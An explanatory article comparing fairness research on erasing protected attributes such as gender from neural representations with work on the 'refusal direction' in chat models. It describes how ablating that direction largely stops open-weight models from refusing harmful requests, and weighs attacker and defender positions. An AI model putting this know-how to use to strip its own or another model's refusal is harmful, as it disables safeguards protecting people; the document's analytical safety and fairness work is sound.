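# What fairness research on removing protected attributes predicts about removing or protecting refusal in language models

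## Protected attributes, refusal and what it means to remove them

Fairness research in machine learning studies how to keep automated decisions from depending on protected attributes such as gender, race or age. Since about 2013, one branch of this research has tried to delete information about these attributes from the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its answer. Language model safety researchers now apply much of the same mathematics to refusal, the trained behaviour of declining requests that a model treats as harmful. Some want to know how easily a person could remove refusal from a model, and others want to make it harder to remove.

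### Representations and readers

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them through weighted sums and a simple nonlinear function, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list that a layer produces for a given input is the input's representation at that layer, also called its activations. A single entry seldom has a clear meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, explains that the unit that produces it often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for patterns across the whole list.

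Suppose a company trains a network to classify CVs by whether they suit a managerial post. The early layers turn a CV into a representation, and the last layer turns the representation into a yes or a no. If most of the managers in the training data were men, anything in a CV that hints at gender helps to predict the label, so training will tend to make the representation encode gender, even though the network isn't trained to predict it.

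Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, use this example but measure the effect on tweets because they knew of no suitable public hiring data. They trained a network only to judge whether a tweet was positive or negative. A second network correctly guessed the author's race (estimated from location and wording) from the first network's representations 64.5% of the time, where chance was 50%. Accuracy rose to 73.5% when they skewed the training data so that each sentiment came mostly from a different racial group.

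That second network is a reader, meaning a function that takes a representation and outputs a guess or a behaviour. The last layer of the CV network is also a reader, since it takes the same list and outputs a hiring recommendation. A linear reader multiplies each number in the list by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A nonlinear reader can combine the numbers in more complicated ways, which some tasks require. For example, a representation might consist of two numbers, each +1 or −1, that match for every woman's CV and differ for every man's. No linear reader can sort these CVs correctly, but a nonlinear reader can do it by multiplying the two numbers, because the product is +1 for every woman and −1 for every man.

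A probe is a classifier that a researcher trains to test whether a network's representations reveal an attribute. To test the CV network for gender, the researcher leaves the network unchanged, collects its representations of a few thousand CVs from applicants whose gender is known, and trains a small classifier to predict gender from them. The researcher then measures the classifier's accuracy on CVs held back from training. If gender was supposed to have been removed, any accuracy above chance is leakage.

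Probe results are easy to over-interpret. A weak probe can miss information that a stronger one would find, and a very flexible probe can fit accidents in the data, so researchers often compare its score with the score it gets on randomly assigned labels. Barez and colleagues also stress that a representation can hold information that no later layer uses, so a probe that recovers gender does not show that gender affected anyone's chances.

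Tests of behaviour can mislead in the other direction, by missing a potential source of bias inside the model. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) examined how several language models internally represent a user's expertise. Gender, race and socioeconomic status shifted that representation even in cases where tests of the models' outputs found no disparity between groups. When the researchers intervened on the representation, the outputs changed.

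### Why remove an attribute from a representation

The obvious remedy, withholding the attribute from the system, tends to work poorly. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, Reuters, 2018) describes a program that scored job applicants after training on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. The program marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon's engineers neutralised those terms, but they had no guarantee that the program would not sort applicants by some other stand-in for gender. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017.

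*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) measured how well gender can be predicted from text after such editing. De-Arteaga and colleagues gathered 397,340 online biographies across 28 occupations and deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr". They trained classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text, using a sample balanced by gender and occupation. A classifier based only on which words occurred was right 65.5% of the time and a neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. So many ordinary words correlate with gender that deleting all of them was not feasible. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the problem to orchestra auditions behind a curtain, where the panel can still hear the candidates' shoes, so orchestras also roll out a carpet or ask candidates to take their shoes off.

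Working on the representation instead of the text is meant to remove both the protected attribute and the clues that reveal it. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) proposed that an impartial party turn each person's data into a representation that keeps as much information as possible except membership of the protected group. A vendor, such as a firm that sells credit scores, would then see only the representation. Nobody would have to inspect the vendor's methods, because the vendor would have no information about group membership to use.

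Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, proved a version of this promise, and the argument is short. Call the two groups 0 and 1, and let *g* be any yes-or-no classifier that someone later builds on the representation. Its unfairness, by the standard they call demographic parity, is the gap between the groups in the rate of yes answers:

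gap(*g*) = | P(*g* = 1 | group 0) − P(*g* = 1 | group 1) |

Now let *h* be an adversary, a reader whose only job is to guess the group. Score it by

score(*h*) = P(*h* = 0 | group 0) + P(*h* = 1 | group 1) − 1,

which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for perfect guessing. Any unfair classifier doubles as an adversary. If a hiring classifier says yes to 30% of women and 50% of men, its gap is 0.2. Guessing "man" whenever it says yes, and "woman" otherwise, is right for 70% of the women and 50% of the men, which scores 0.7 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.2. The best possible adversary scores at least as well as this one, so its score is an upper limit on the gap of every classifier that could exist. If even the best adversary scores 0, no later decision can favour either group, whether the vendor is indifferent to fairness or sets out to discriminate.

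*Full independence* is the name for that condition: no reader of any kind can recover anything about the attribute from the representation. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) reaches the same guarantee from a basic result of information theory, the data processing inequality, by which no amount of further computation on a representation can add information about the attribute that the representation lacks. One clean-up then covers tasks that nobody has thought of yet. (Equal rates of yes are not always the right goal. Madras and colleagues point out that the standard is less useful where the groups really do differ in the outcome at issue, and they prove a similar bound for equal error rates.)

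The guarantee is stated for the "best possible adversary", but in practice it is only as good as the particular adversary the engineer trains. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, warned that downstream users with more powerful models than the engineer's might still recover the attribute, which is a problem for any regulator who has to certify the result.

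The practical need remains in newer systems. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) tested 29 language models on hiring decisions and found that they systematically favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, compared two remedies for language models that screen CVs. Instructing the models not to discriminate worked in simple tests but failed once the prompts included realistic detail, such as a company's name and a description of its culture. Interview rates then differed between groups by up to 12%. The models could also infer race from a college affiliation on an otherwise anonymous CV.

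The other remedy, adjusting the representations along the directions that tracked race and gender, reduced the differences to under 1% in most cases and never left them above 2.5%. This adjustment is closely related to linear erasure, which applies a linear or affine map to a representation so that linear readers can no longer recover an attribute. The exact version does this by giving the groups equal average representations. Karvonen and Marks judged success by interview rates, which reflect what the model's later layers do with the adjusted representations. A separate test would be needed to show that no other reader could still recover race from them.

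### Refusal and the refusal direction

Karvonen and Marks also note that their method has the same origins as work on refusal. Developers train chat models to help with ordinary requests and to refuse harmful ones. This refusal comes from the model's own parameters, the numbers that training sets and that determine the computations in every layer, rather than from a filter that a company places around the model to block bad inputs or outputs.

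Researchers look for refusal in representations much as they look for gender. They average a model's representations of many harmful requests, average its representations of many harmless ones, and subtract:

refusal direction = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The result is a list of numbers as long as the representation itself, and it gives the direction from the typical harmless request to the typical harmful one. A linear reader can use these numbers as weights, computing a weighted sum of the numbers in a new request's representation to measure how far the request lies along that direction. Doing the same subtraction with women's and men's CVs would give a gender direction.

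*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that in each of 13 chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, a single direction in the model's activations largely controlled refusal. Removing this direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, with little loss of general ability. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests too.

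Calling it the "refusal direction" goes slightly beyond what the experiment showed. Arditi and colleagues write that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, and that the result might not hold for untested models, especially larger ones. Barez and colleagues add that a direction that can switch a behaviour on and off need not be the only place where the model represents it, so refusal may involve several directions.

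The finding matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to inspect and change. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can monitor it for misuse and withdraw a faulty version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company withdrew after outsiders found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, because other people already have copies.

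Anyone who has such a copy can switch off any external filter that came with it. The remaining protection, including refusal, is what training put into the parameters, and the holder can change those too. Casper and colleagues think that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make this laborious.

### Who wants what

A fairness engineer wants a protected attribute to be unrecoverable from a representation by anyone, at any time, for any purpose. If gender can still be recovered with even one probe, that is a problem, because a vendor could build the same probe. The engineer also wants the rest of the representation to stay useful, since otherwise there would be no point in releasing it.

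The attacker has a copy of an open-weight model and wants it to stop refusing. To succeed, the attacker only has to stop the model's later layers from turning a representation of a harmful request into a refusal. A researcher's probe may still be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones afterwards, but that doesn't matter to the attacker as long as the model answers the requests well.

The defender is the developer, who wants refusal to keep working and to be hard to remove. Making the representations fully independent of whether a request is harmful wouldn't help, because the later layers would then have no basis for refusing some requests and not others. The defender needs the model to be able to use this information, but also needs it to be hard for an attacker to find or disable. It isn't obvious that both are possible at once.

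Fairness researchers have found over more than a decade that it is hard to remove an attribute from a representation. Whether their experience should worry the attacker or the defender depends on which of them is in the fairness engineer's position. The attacker removes refusal from a representation with much the same tools the engineer uses, and so might also find that information survives the removal. The defender resembles the engineer in another way, because both release something they cannot recall, and it has to withstand whatever strangers build to read it.

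## What fairness experiments found after attributes were removed

Most experiments on removing a protected attribute have two stages. Researchers first change a network's representations until a classifier can no longer predict the attribute from them. They then train a second classifier on the changed representations and measure its accuracy. In the main experiments from 2018 to 2022, the second classifier usually did better than the first, often by a wide margin, even when the two had the same design. Methods from 2025 and 2026 have narrowed the gap, and one has almost closed it on the standard tests, though sometimes with serious drawbacks.

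### Training against an adversary

Elazar and Goldberg showed that a network trained to classify the sentiment of tweets also encodes the author's race. They then tried to remove the race information with adversarial training, a popular method at the time. Their network had an encoder, which turned a tweet into a representation, and a classifier, which predicted sentiment from the representation. Adversarial training adds an adversary, which predicts race from the same representation. All three parts train together. The adversary gets better at predicting race, while the encoder learns to produce representations from which the classifier predicts sentiment well and the adversary predicts race poorly.

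A device called gradient reversal makes this possible in a single training run. In ordinary training, the computer runs an example through the network, measures the error of the output, and works backwards to find how a small change in each parameter would affect that error. These sensitivities make up the gradient, and training nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the error. A gradient reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. On the way forwards it passes the representation along unchanged. On the way backwards it multiplies the gradient by −λ, where λ is a positive number that the researcher chooses. The adversary's own parameters therefore move so as to lower its error on race, but the signal reaches the encoder with its sign flipped and moves the encoder's parameters so as to raise that error. In effect, the encoder minimises

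error on sentiment − λ × error on race,

while the adversary minimises the error on race.

After 50 passes through the data, the adversary guessed race correctly 49.0% of the time, where chance was 50%, so by that measure the training had worked. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network, the attacker, to guess race from the encoder's representations. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same tweets, but it was right 56.0% of the time. On another 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, it was right 59.7% of the time.

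They repeated the experiment with gender and age, and with a second task, predicting whether a tweet mentions another user. They also tried to strengthen the adversary for three of the four combinations. The table gives the accuracy of a freshly trained attacker in each case.

| Task | Attribute | No adversary | Standard adversary | Best strengthened adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 54.8% |
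| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | – |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 54.1% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 53.2% |

To strengthen the adversary, Elazar and Goldberg made it larger (up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300), raised λ, or trained the encoder against several adversaries at once. No setting was best in every case. With λ at 5, the sentiment classifier never got above chance, and with ten adversaries, the main task failed to train. On their skewed data, where race and sentiment were correlated, the attacker still recovered race with 60.6% accuracy after training with the standard adversary. Nearly every variation raised that accuracy, by up to ten points, and only a set of five adversaries lowered it, to 58.6%.

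It is odd that an attacker network succeeded after an identical adversary had failed during training. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out the possibility that the encoder had cleaned only its training tweets, because attackers scored 58% to 64% even on those. Rare words seem to be part of the explanation. The tweets that attackers consistently got right contained rarer words than the tweets they disagreed on, and the encoder may have seen those words too seldom to learn to hide them. Training may also contribute, because the encoder changes at every step. The adversary therefore has to learn from changing representations, while the attacker trains on fixed ones.

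The leakage in these experiments is modest. An attacker that is right 56% of the time is of little use for identifying one person's race, and on the sentiment task adversarial training had removed more than half of the accuracy above chance. The more serious problem is that the adversary's score is unreliable evidence of removal. An engineer who saw only the 49.0% score would have concluded that race was gone. Elazar and Goldberg recommend checking with a separately trained attacker, preferably on new data.

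### Word embeddings after debiasing

Other researchers edited representations directly, without an adversary. Their main test case was word embeddings, which represent each word as one fixed list of numbers. These lists are learned from large amounts of text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed measuring a word's gender bias by how far it lies along the direction from "she" to "he". They set this measure to zero for every word except those gendered by definition, such as "mother". In 2018 Zhao and colleagues trained new embeddings that concentrated gender in the last number of each list, so that users could drop it. Both groups reported large reductions in bias on this measure and no loss on standard tests of word similarity.

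Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested both sets of embeddings for gender in other ways. They took the 500 words that leaned most strongly male before debiasing and the 500 that leaned most strongly female, and used an algorithm to sort them into two groups by similarity, without gender labels. The groups matched the words' original leaning 92.5% of the time for the 2016 method and 85.6% for the 2018 one. Gonen and Goldberg also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 words to predict their original leaning and tested it on 4,000 others. It was 88.9% accurate for the 2016 method and 96.5% for the 2018 one, compared with a little over 98% on the ordinary embeddings.

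Much of the bias remained because removing one direction hardly changes how similar most words are to each other. After debiasing, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that screens CVs could pick up on such groupings without using an explicitly gendered word. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the two debiasing methods had mostly hidden the bias.

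Their result does not show that gender survives every linear method, though. Both methods targeted a gender direction that people defined from pairs such as "he" and "she", and a linear classifier might have been able to use other directions. A comparison published the following year suggests that there were many. A linear classifier could still tell male-leaning from female-leaning words 80.7% of the time after the removal of ten hand-picked gender directions, but only 54.4% of the time when the ten directions were learned from the data.

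### Removing one direction after another

That comparison comes from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, who introduced a method called iterative nullspace projection. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier, with weights *w*, to guess gender from the weighted sum *w*·*x* of each representation *x*.
2. Change each representation by the smallest amount that brings this sum to zero, which means replacing *x* with *x* − ((*w*·*x*) / (*w*·*w*)) *w*. The classifier now gives every word the same score, so it has become useless.
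3. Train a new linear classifier on the changed representations. It will often still beat chance, because several directions correlate with gender. Remove its direction too.
4. Stop when no new linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common group.

For an attribute with two values, each round uses up one dimension of the representation.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on embeddings of common English words, using the 7,500 most male-leaning, the 7,500 most female-leaning and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%. The clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had found also disappeared. The score for how well clusters matched gender, where 100% is a perfect match, fell from 100% to 0.31%.

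A neural network with a single hidden layer, however, still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. Words also kept many of their old neighbours. The correlation between a profession's original bias and the share of male-leaning words among its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Ravfogel and colleagues expected these results, since the method is meant to protect only against linear classifiers. A footnote reports that a nonlinear classifier of the type Gonen and Goldberg had used successfully did no better than chance on these embeddings, so that test alone would have suggested that gender was gone.

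The method did make some decisions fairer. Ravfogel and colleagues applied it to representations from the language model BERT of the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues had collected, then trained a linear classifier to predict professions. Erasure reduced the gap between men and women in the classifier's success at recognising a profession from 0.184 to 0.095 (the root mean square over 28 professions), while overall accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. Because the classifier was linear, the gender information that nonlinear classifiers could still recover did not affect its decisions.

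A smaller gap can also survive linear erasure because a linear classifier may still be able to recover gender among the nurses alone, even if it can't across all the biographies. To reduce this problem, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each round's classifier on one randomly chosen profession. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) still found this problem when they applied a current method of exact linear erasure to four image models. In all four, the erased attribute was detectable among images with the same task label.

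Blocking linear classifiers did not require the many rounds, however. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reported comparable protection from a single projection based on the groups' averages. This makes sense because a linear classifier has no signal to use once those averages are equal.

### Erasure with kernels

Linear erasure left nonlinear traces, so later work ran the same kind of procedure against nonlinear classifiers. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) used kernels, which keep much of the convenience of linear methods. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaced the linear classifier in the loop with a neural network.

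A kernel is a formula that takes two representations and returns a number for how similar they are. Many kernels give the same result as expanding each representation into a much longer list of numbers, multiplying the two long lists entry by entry, and adding up the products. The computer doesn't have to write out the long lists, which for some kernels are infinite. With a simple polynomial kernel, the long list includes the product of every pair of numbers in the original representation. A linear reader of the long list can therefore do things that would require a nonlinear reader of the original. In the earlier example of CVs whose two numbers match for women and differ for men, the long list includes the product of those two numbers, and a linear reader can sort the CVs by that entry alone.

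Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from the expanded representations with a linear method, then trained a small neural network to turn the result back into representations of the original length. They hoped to find one kernel whose expanded representations captured all the gender information, because erasing gender there would prevent any classifier from recovering it. They again used the male-leaning and female-leaning words. Before erasure, classifiers with every kernel they tried were right more than 99% of the time.

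Erasure worked fairly well against a classifier that used the same kernel and settings as the erasure. With a polynomial kernel, that classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell to 59% on average, and the averages for the different kernels ranged from 49% to 75%. Erasure gave almost no protection against other classifiers. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a polynomial classifier with different settings still predicted gender with 98% accuracy. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel the erasure had used. Combining several kernels did not help.

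Ravfogel and colleagues' explanation is that each kernel, with each choice of settings, corresponds to a different long list of features, and these lists don't nest neatly inside one another. Removing gender from one list can therefore leave it readable in another. In a separate test on BERT's representations of biographies, the erasure reduced accuracy at predicting professions only from 76.9% to 74.2%. That loss is small, but other classifiers could still find a lot of gender information in the word embeddings.

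Figures such as 97% probably overstate how much leakage to expect elsewhere. The words in these experiments come from the two extremes of a scale computed from the embeddings, so gender was exceptionally easy to read before any removal. In the tweets, the leakage after adversarial training was only 6 to 13 points above chance. In all the experiments, a method's success against the reader it had trained against was a poor guide to its success against other readers. In nearly all of them, the reader that recovered the attribute had also been trained on the erased representations with labelled examples, an advantage that the existing later layers of a network don't have.

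### Making the groups indistinguishable

More recent methods try to make the representations fully independent of gender, rather than just stop a classifier from predicting it. Full independence requires the representations of women's and men's biographies to follow exactly the same distribution. It is hard to get close to this without destroying the other information in the representations.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, used a kernel to measure how far apart the two distributions were, and searched for a projection that brought them together. Their method, LEOPARD, lets the user choose how many dimensions to keep. The edit is still a linear map, but it deletes far more than linear erasure needs to. On BERT's 768-dimensional representations of the biographies, they compared LEOPARD with FaRM and KRaM, two earlier methods that train neural networks to scatter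 the representations within each group. Always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5% of the time.

| Representation | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |

Gender accuracy is close to chance in the last row, but the price is about 26 points of accuracy on professions.

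These figures also depend on which classifier is used to recover gender. Saillenfest and Lemberger used a standard neural network classifier from a widely used software library. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, considered this type of test too narrow. They ran ten classifiers (three neural networks and seven kernel classifiers with different settings) and counted only the highest score. The earlier methods they tested included FaRM and KRaM but not LEOPARD. With the best of these methods, the highest score was still 8 to 12 points above chance on ordinary BERT representations, and 12 to 14 points above chance when they first trained BERT further on the main task.

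Their own method, Obliviator, starts from a measure of statistical dependence called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion. Let *f* be a smooth function that turns a representation into a single number, and let *g* do the same for gender. If the representation contains any trace of gender, then for some choice of *f* and *g* the two numbers will tend to rise and fall together. The criterion finds the pair with the strongest such relationship, then the next strongest, and so on, and adds up the squares of their strengths:

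dependence = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …

A kernel computes the sum directly, without searching for the functions one by one. With a suitable kernel, the sum is zero only if the representation and gender are fully independent. The 2022 method used a kernel to expand the representation into a longer list of features and removed gender from that list linearly, so a classifier that combined the features nonlinearly could still recover gender. Obliviator applies the criterion to the finished representation, so it must prevent every function *f* that a later classifier might apply from recovering gender.

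The method alternates between two steps. In the first, a small neural network learns a new representation that depends as little as possible on gender but as much as possible on the original representation and, if labels are available, on the profession. In the second, the method finds functions of this new representation that are uncorrelated with gender and carry as much of the useful information as possible. The values of these functions become the input to the next round. Going gradually matters, because when Akbari and colleagues trained a single network to do everything at once, the accuracy of predicting both gender and profession fell for a while and then levelled off, with gender still recoverable.

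With the full procedure, leakage fell to nearly zero against all ten probes, on the biographies and on two sets of tweets. Akbari and colleagues then tried new probes, a neural network with five hidden layers and several random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees), which did no better than the original ten. By the end of the erasure, the five-layer network could barely beat chance even on its training data. That is stronger evidence of erasure than a low score on new examples, because a flexible network can usually memorise its training data if there is any difference it can use.

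This is the main exception to the pessimistic reading of the earlier experiments. Near-zero leakage carried over to classifiers not used in the erasure, where the methods of 2018 to 2022 had failed. It is still not a proof, because the researchers have to estimate the criterion from a limited sample and approximate the kernel to keep the computation manageable. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reports an even better balance between erasure and usefulness with a different method, but that method also has no guarantee that training will reach the ideal conditions its theory assumes.

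The loss of task accuracy from Obliviator varies a great deal. It is smaller when the method has access to the task labels, and it also depends on the model. On the biographies, profession accuracy fell about as much for GPT-2 as for BERT, and less for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. With a DeepSeek model of 7 billion parameters and access to the labels, Obliviator could reduce the accuracy of predicting gender almost to chance with only a mild loss of profession accuracy. Akbari and colleagues infer that the trade-off depends on how closely gender and profession are linked in a particular model's representations, and that more capable models represent the two more separately. That may be right, but the evidence comes from only four models, none of them large by current standards. The Llama and DeepSeek representations are also several times longer than BERT's, which could by itself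 make it easier to remove one attribute without damaging another.

A better model may not help much when the attribute and the task are correlated in the data. Akbari and colleagues tested this on tweets, without giving the method the sentiment labels. When race and sentiment were unrelated, reducing the accuracy of race prediction to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of the happy tweets came from one group and 80% of the sad ones from the other, sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4% to 57.8%. Ravfogel and colleagues found the same pattern in 2020 with iterative nullspace projection, which lowered accuracy by one point on balanced tweets and by 17 points at the 80% skew. Akbari and colleagues attribute the loss to the skewed sample, which distorts the estimate of the dependence. But some of the loss is unavoidable, because anything that reveals a tweet's sentiment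 also reveals something about the author's race. Whether a request is harmful and whether a model should refuse it are even more closely correlated.

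## What is proved about linear erasure, and where the proof stops

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a single projection can replace the many rounds of iterative nullspace projection for any attribute with two values. Their theorem is exact but covers only linear functions of the model's representations, and a language model also computes nonlinear ones.

### Equal averages

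The theorem covers readers that compute a score, *b* + *w*·*x*, where *x* is the representation, *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. A loss function turns the score and the true group into a penalty. It is convex if the penalty for the average of two scores is never more than the average of their two penalties. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a classifier. A constant guess is a reader with *w* = 0, which gives every input the same score.

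Belrose and colleagues proved that the following conditions always hold or fail together:

- For every convex loss, no linear reader has a lower average loss than the best constant guess.
- The groups have the same mean representation.
- Every number in the representation has zero covariance with the group label.

This is linear guardedness. It also means that every linear reader's average score is the same in both groups.

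If every group has the same mean representation, no linear reader can do better than a constant guess. Because the loss is convex, replacing each representation with its group's mean cannot raise the reader's average loss. When the means are equal, this replacement makes all inputs identical, so the reader gives the same output for each one. The original reader's average loss was therefore no lower than that of a constant guess.

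To see that equal means are also necessary, start from the best constant guess under cross-entropy and adjust the weights slightly. If a share *p* of the inputs belongs to group 1, the slope of the average loss with respect to the weights is

−*p*(1 − *p*) × (mean of group 1 − mean of group 0).

If the means differ, the gradient of the loss at the constant guess is not zero. Moving the weights slightly in the direction of that difference then lowers the loss, so a linear reader can beat the constant guess.

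### The smallest change that equalises the means

Many linear maps would make the means equal, including one that sets every representation to zero. Belrose and colleagues derived the map that does it with the smallest average squared change:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*)

The last part of the formula works from right to left:

1. Subtract *μ*, the mean of all the representations.
2. Multiply by *W*, the whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction and its numbers are uncorrelated.
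3. Apply *P*, which keeps only the part of the result that lies along the directions correlated with the label.
4. Multiply by *W*⁺, which undoes the whitening.

The result is the part of *x* that carries the linear information about the label, and the formula subtracts it from *x*.

With two groups this becomes simpler. Let *d* be the difference between the two group means and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. If Σ has an inverse, the formula reduces to

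*r*(*x*) = *x* − [ (*d*·Σ⁻¹(*x* − *μ*)) / (*d*·Σ⁻¹*d*) ] *d*.

The bracketed term is a single number, so every representation moves along the same line and the data loses one dimension. Erasing an attribute with *k* values removes at most *k* − 1 dimensions. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech, which had 18 values, from a layer of BERT, their method removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360, and a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than always guessing the most common one.

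Whitening matters when the numbers in a representation are correlated. Suppose the first number is +1 or −1 at random, independent of gender. The second number is the first plus 1 for women, and the first minus 1 for men. Setting the second number to 0 would remove gender, with an average squared change of 2. The formula above replaces it with a copy of the first number, which also removes gender but has an average squared change of only 1, because the copy preserves the part of the second number that was unrelated to gender.

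The older method of projecting out the difference between the means also guarantees linear guardedness, but it usually changes the representations more. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that a new linear classifier trained on the erased representations, without a penalty on large weights, makes the same predictions for every projection that removes the same directions. The choice of projection does matter when the layer that reads the representations stays unchanged, as is usual in a language model.

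Retraining can also bring back some unfairness. A classifier using BERT's representations of the biographies recognised men's and women's professions at different rates. Belrose and colleagues' method reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while the classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Retraining the classifier on the erased representations raised the gap back to 0.158. This is consistent with the theorem, since gender can still be recoverable within a profession.

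The means are exactly equal only in the data used to compute the map, and they will differ somewhat in new data. He and colleagues point out that training and testing a linear probe on that same fitting data, a common check, is therefore worthless, because the probe will score at chance by construction, whatever would happen on other data.

### A worked example

Suppose a representation has two numbers and each group has two members. The overall mean is (0, 0), and the group means are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so *d* = (2, 0). The numbers are uncorrelated, with variances 1 and 5. Putting these values into the formula gives *r*(*x*) = *x* − (first number, 0), so erasure sets the first number to zero and leaves the second unchanged.

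| Group | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| 0 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (1, −3) | (0, −3) |
| 1 | (1, 3) | (0, 3) |

Before erasure, the sign of the first number identified the group. Afterwards both groups have mean (0, 0), so the theorem applies. A constant guess of 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25. Consider the linear reader 0.5 + 0.1*y*, where *y* is the second number. It guesses 0.8 at the point with *y* = 3 and 0.2 at the point with *y* = −3, but the right answer is 1 at both. Its average squared error over all four points is 0.30, which is worse than the constant guess. No other linear reader beats 0.25 either.

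Yet a nonlinear classifier can still determine the group from *y* alone. If the absolute value of *y* is greater than 2, the point belongs to group 1, and otherwise it belongs to group 0. This rule is always right, even though erasure has removed the linear information about the group.

The example also shows that a linear reader can be more accurate than a constant guess even where the theorem applies. A reader that guesses group 1 if *y* is greater than 2, and group 0 otherwise, is linear because it only compares *y* with a threshold. It is right for three of the four points, while a constant guess is right for two. The theorem covers only convex losses, and the share of wrong answers is not a convex loss. In a more extreme case, everyone in group 0 has the value 0, while 99% of group 1 have the value 1 and the other 1% have −99. The means are equal, but if the groups are the same size,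 a threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer 99.5% of the time.

An ordinary linear probe would miss both of these thresholds, because training minimises a convex loss and would settle on a constant guess. Real representations are also less contrived. In Belrose and colleagues' test on BERT, linear classifiers' accuracy at predicting gender fell to chance. But requiring equal means is weaker than requiring that no linear rule beat chance, and the difference matters later in the argument.

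### Why the next layer can undo the guarantee

A language model's later layers are nonlinear, and even a simple nonlinearity can make the missing information available to a linear classifier again. Many networks use units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If one such unit receives *y* and another receives −*y*, their outputs add up to the absolute value of *y*. A linear classifier can then identify every point in the example from the units' outputs, which it could not do from their inputs.

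This seems to conflict with the data processing inequality, since further computation appears to have added information. But the inequality holds for information in the usual sense, which assumes a reader that can compute anything. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure for readers with limited abilities. Choose a family of readers, such as all linear ones, and compare their best performance with and without the representation:

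usable information = lowest loss without *x* − lowest loss with *x*.

If the family includes every possible reader and the loss is cross-entropy, this equals the ordinary measure and the inequality holds. For a smaller family, the inequality can fail. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the original text because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. A program that can only analyse ordinary language gets almost nothing from the encrypted message. Decrypting it increases the information that program can use, even though it adds no information in the usual sense.

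In the worked example, a linear reader gets no usable information about the group from *y*, but gets one full bit from the size of *y*, the maximum for two equally common groups. Taking the size of *y* makes the information usable to a linear reader, just as decryption does for the language program. Linear erasure at one layer therefore limits what a linear reader can find at that layer, but not what it can find at the next.

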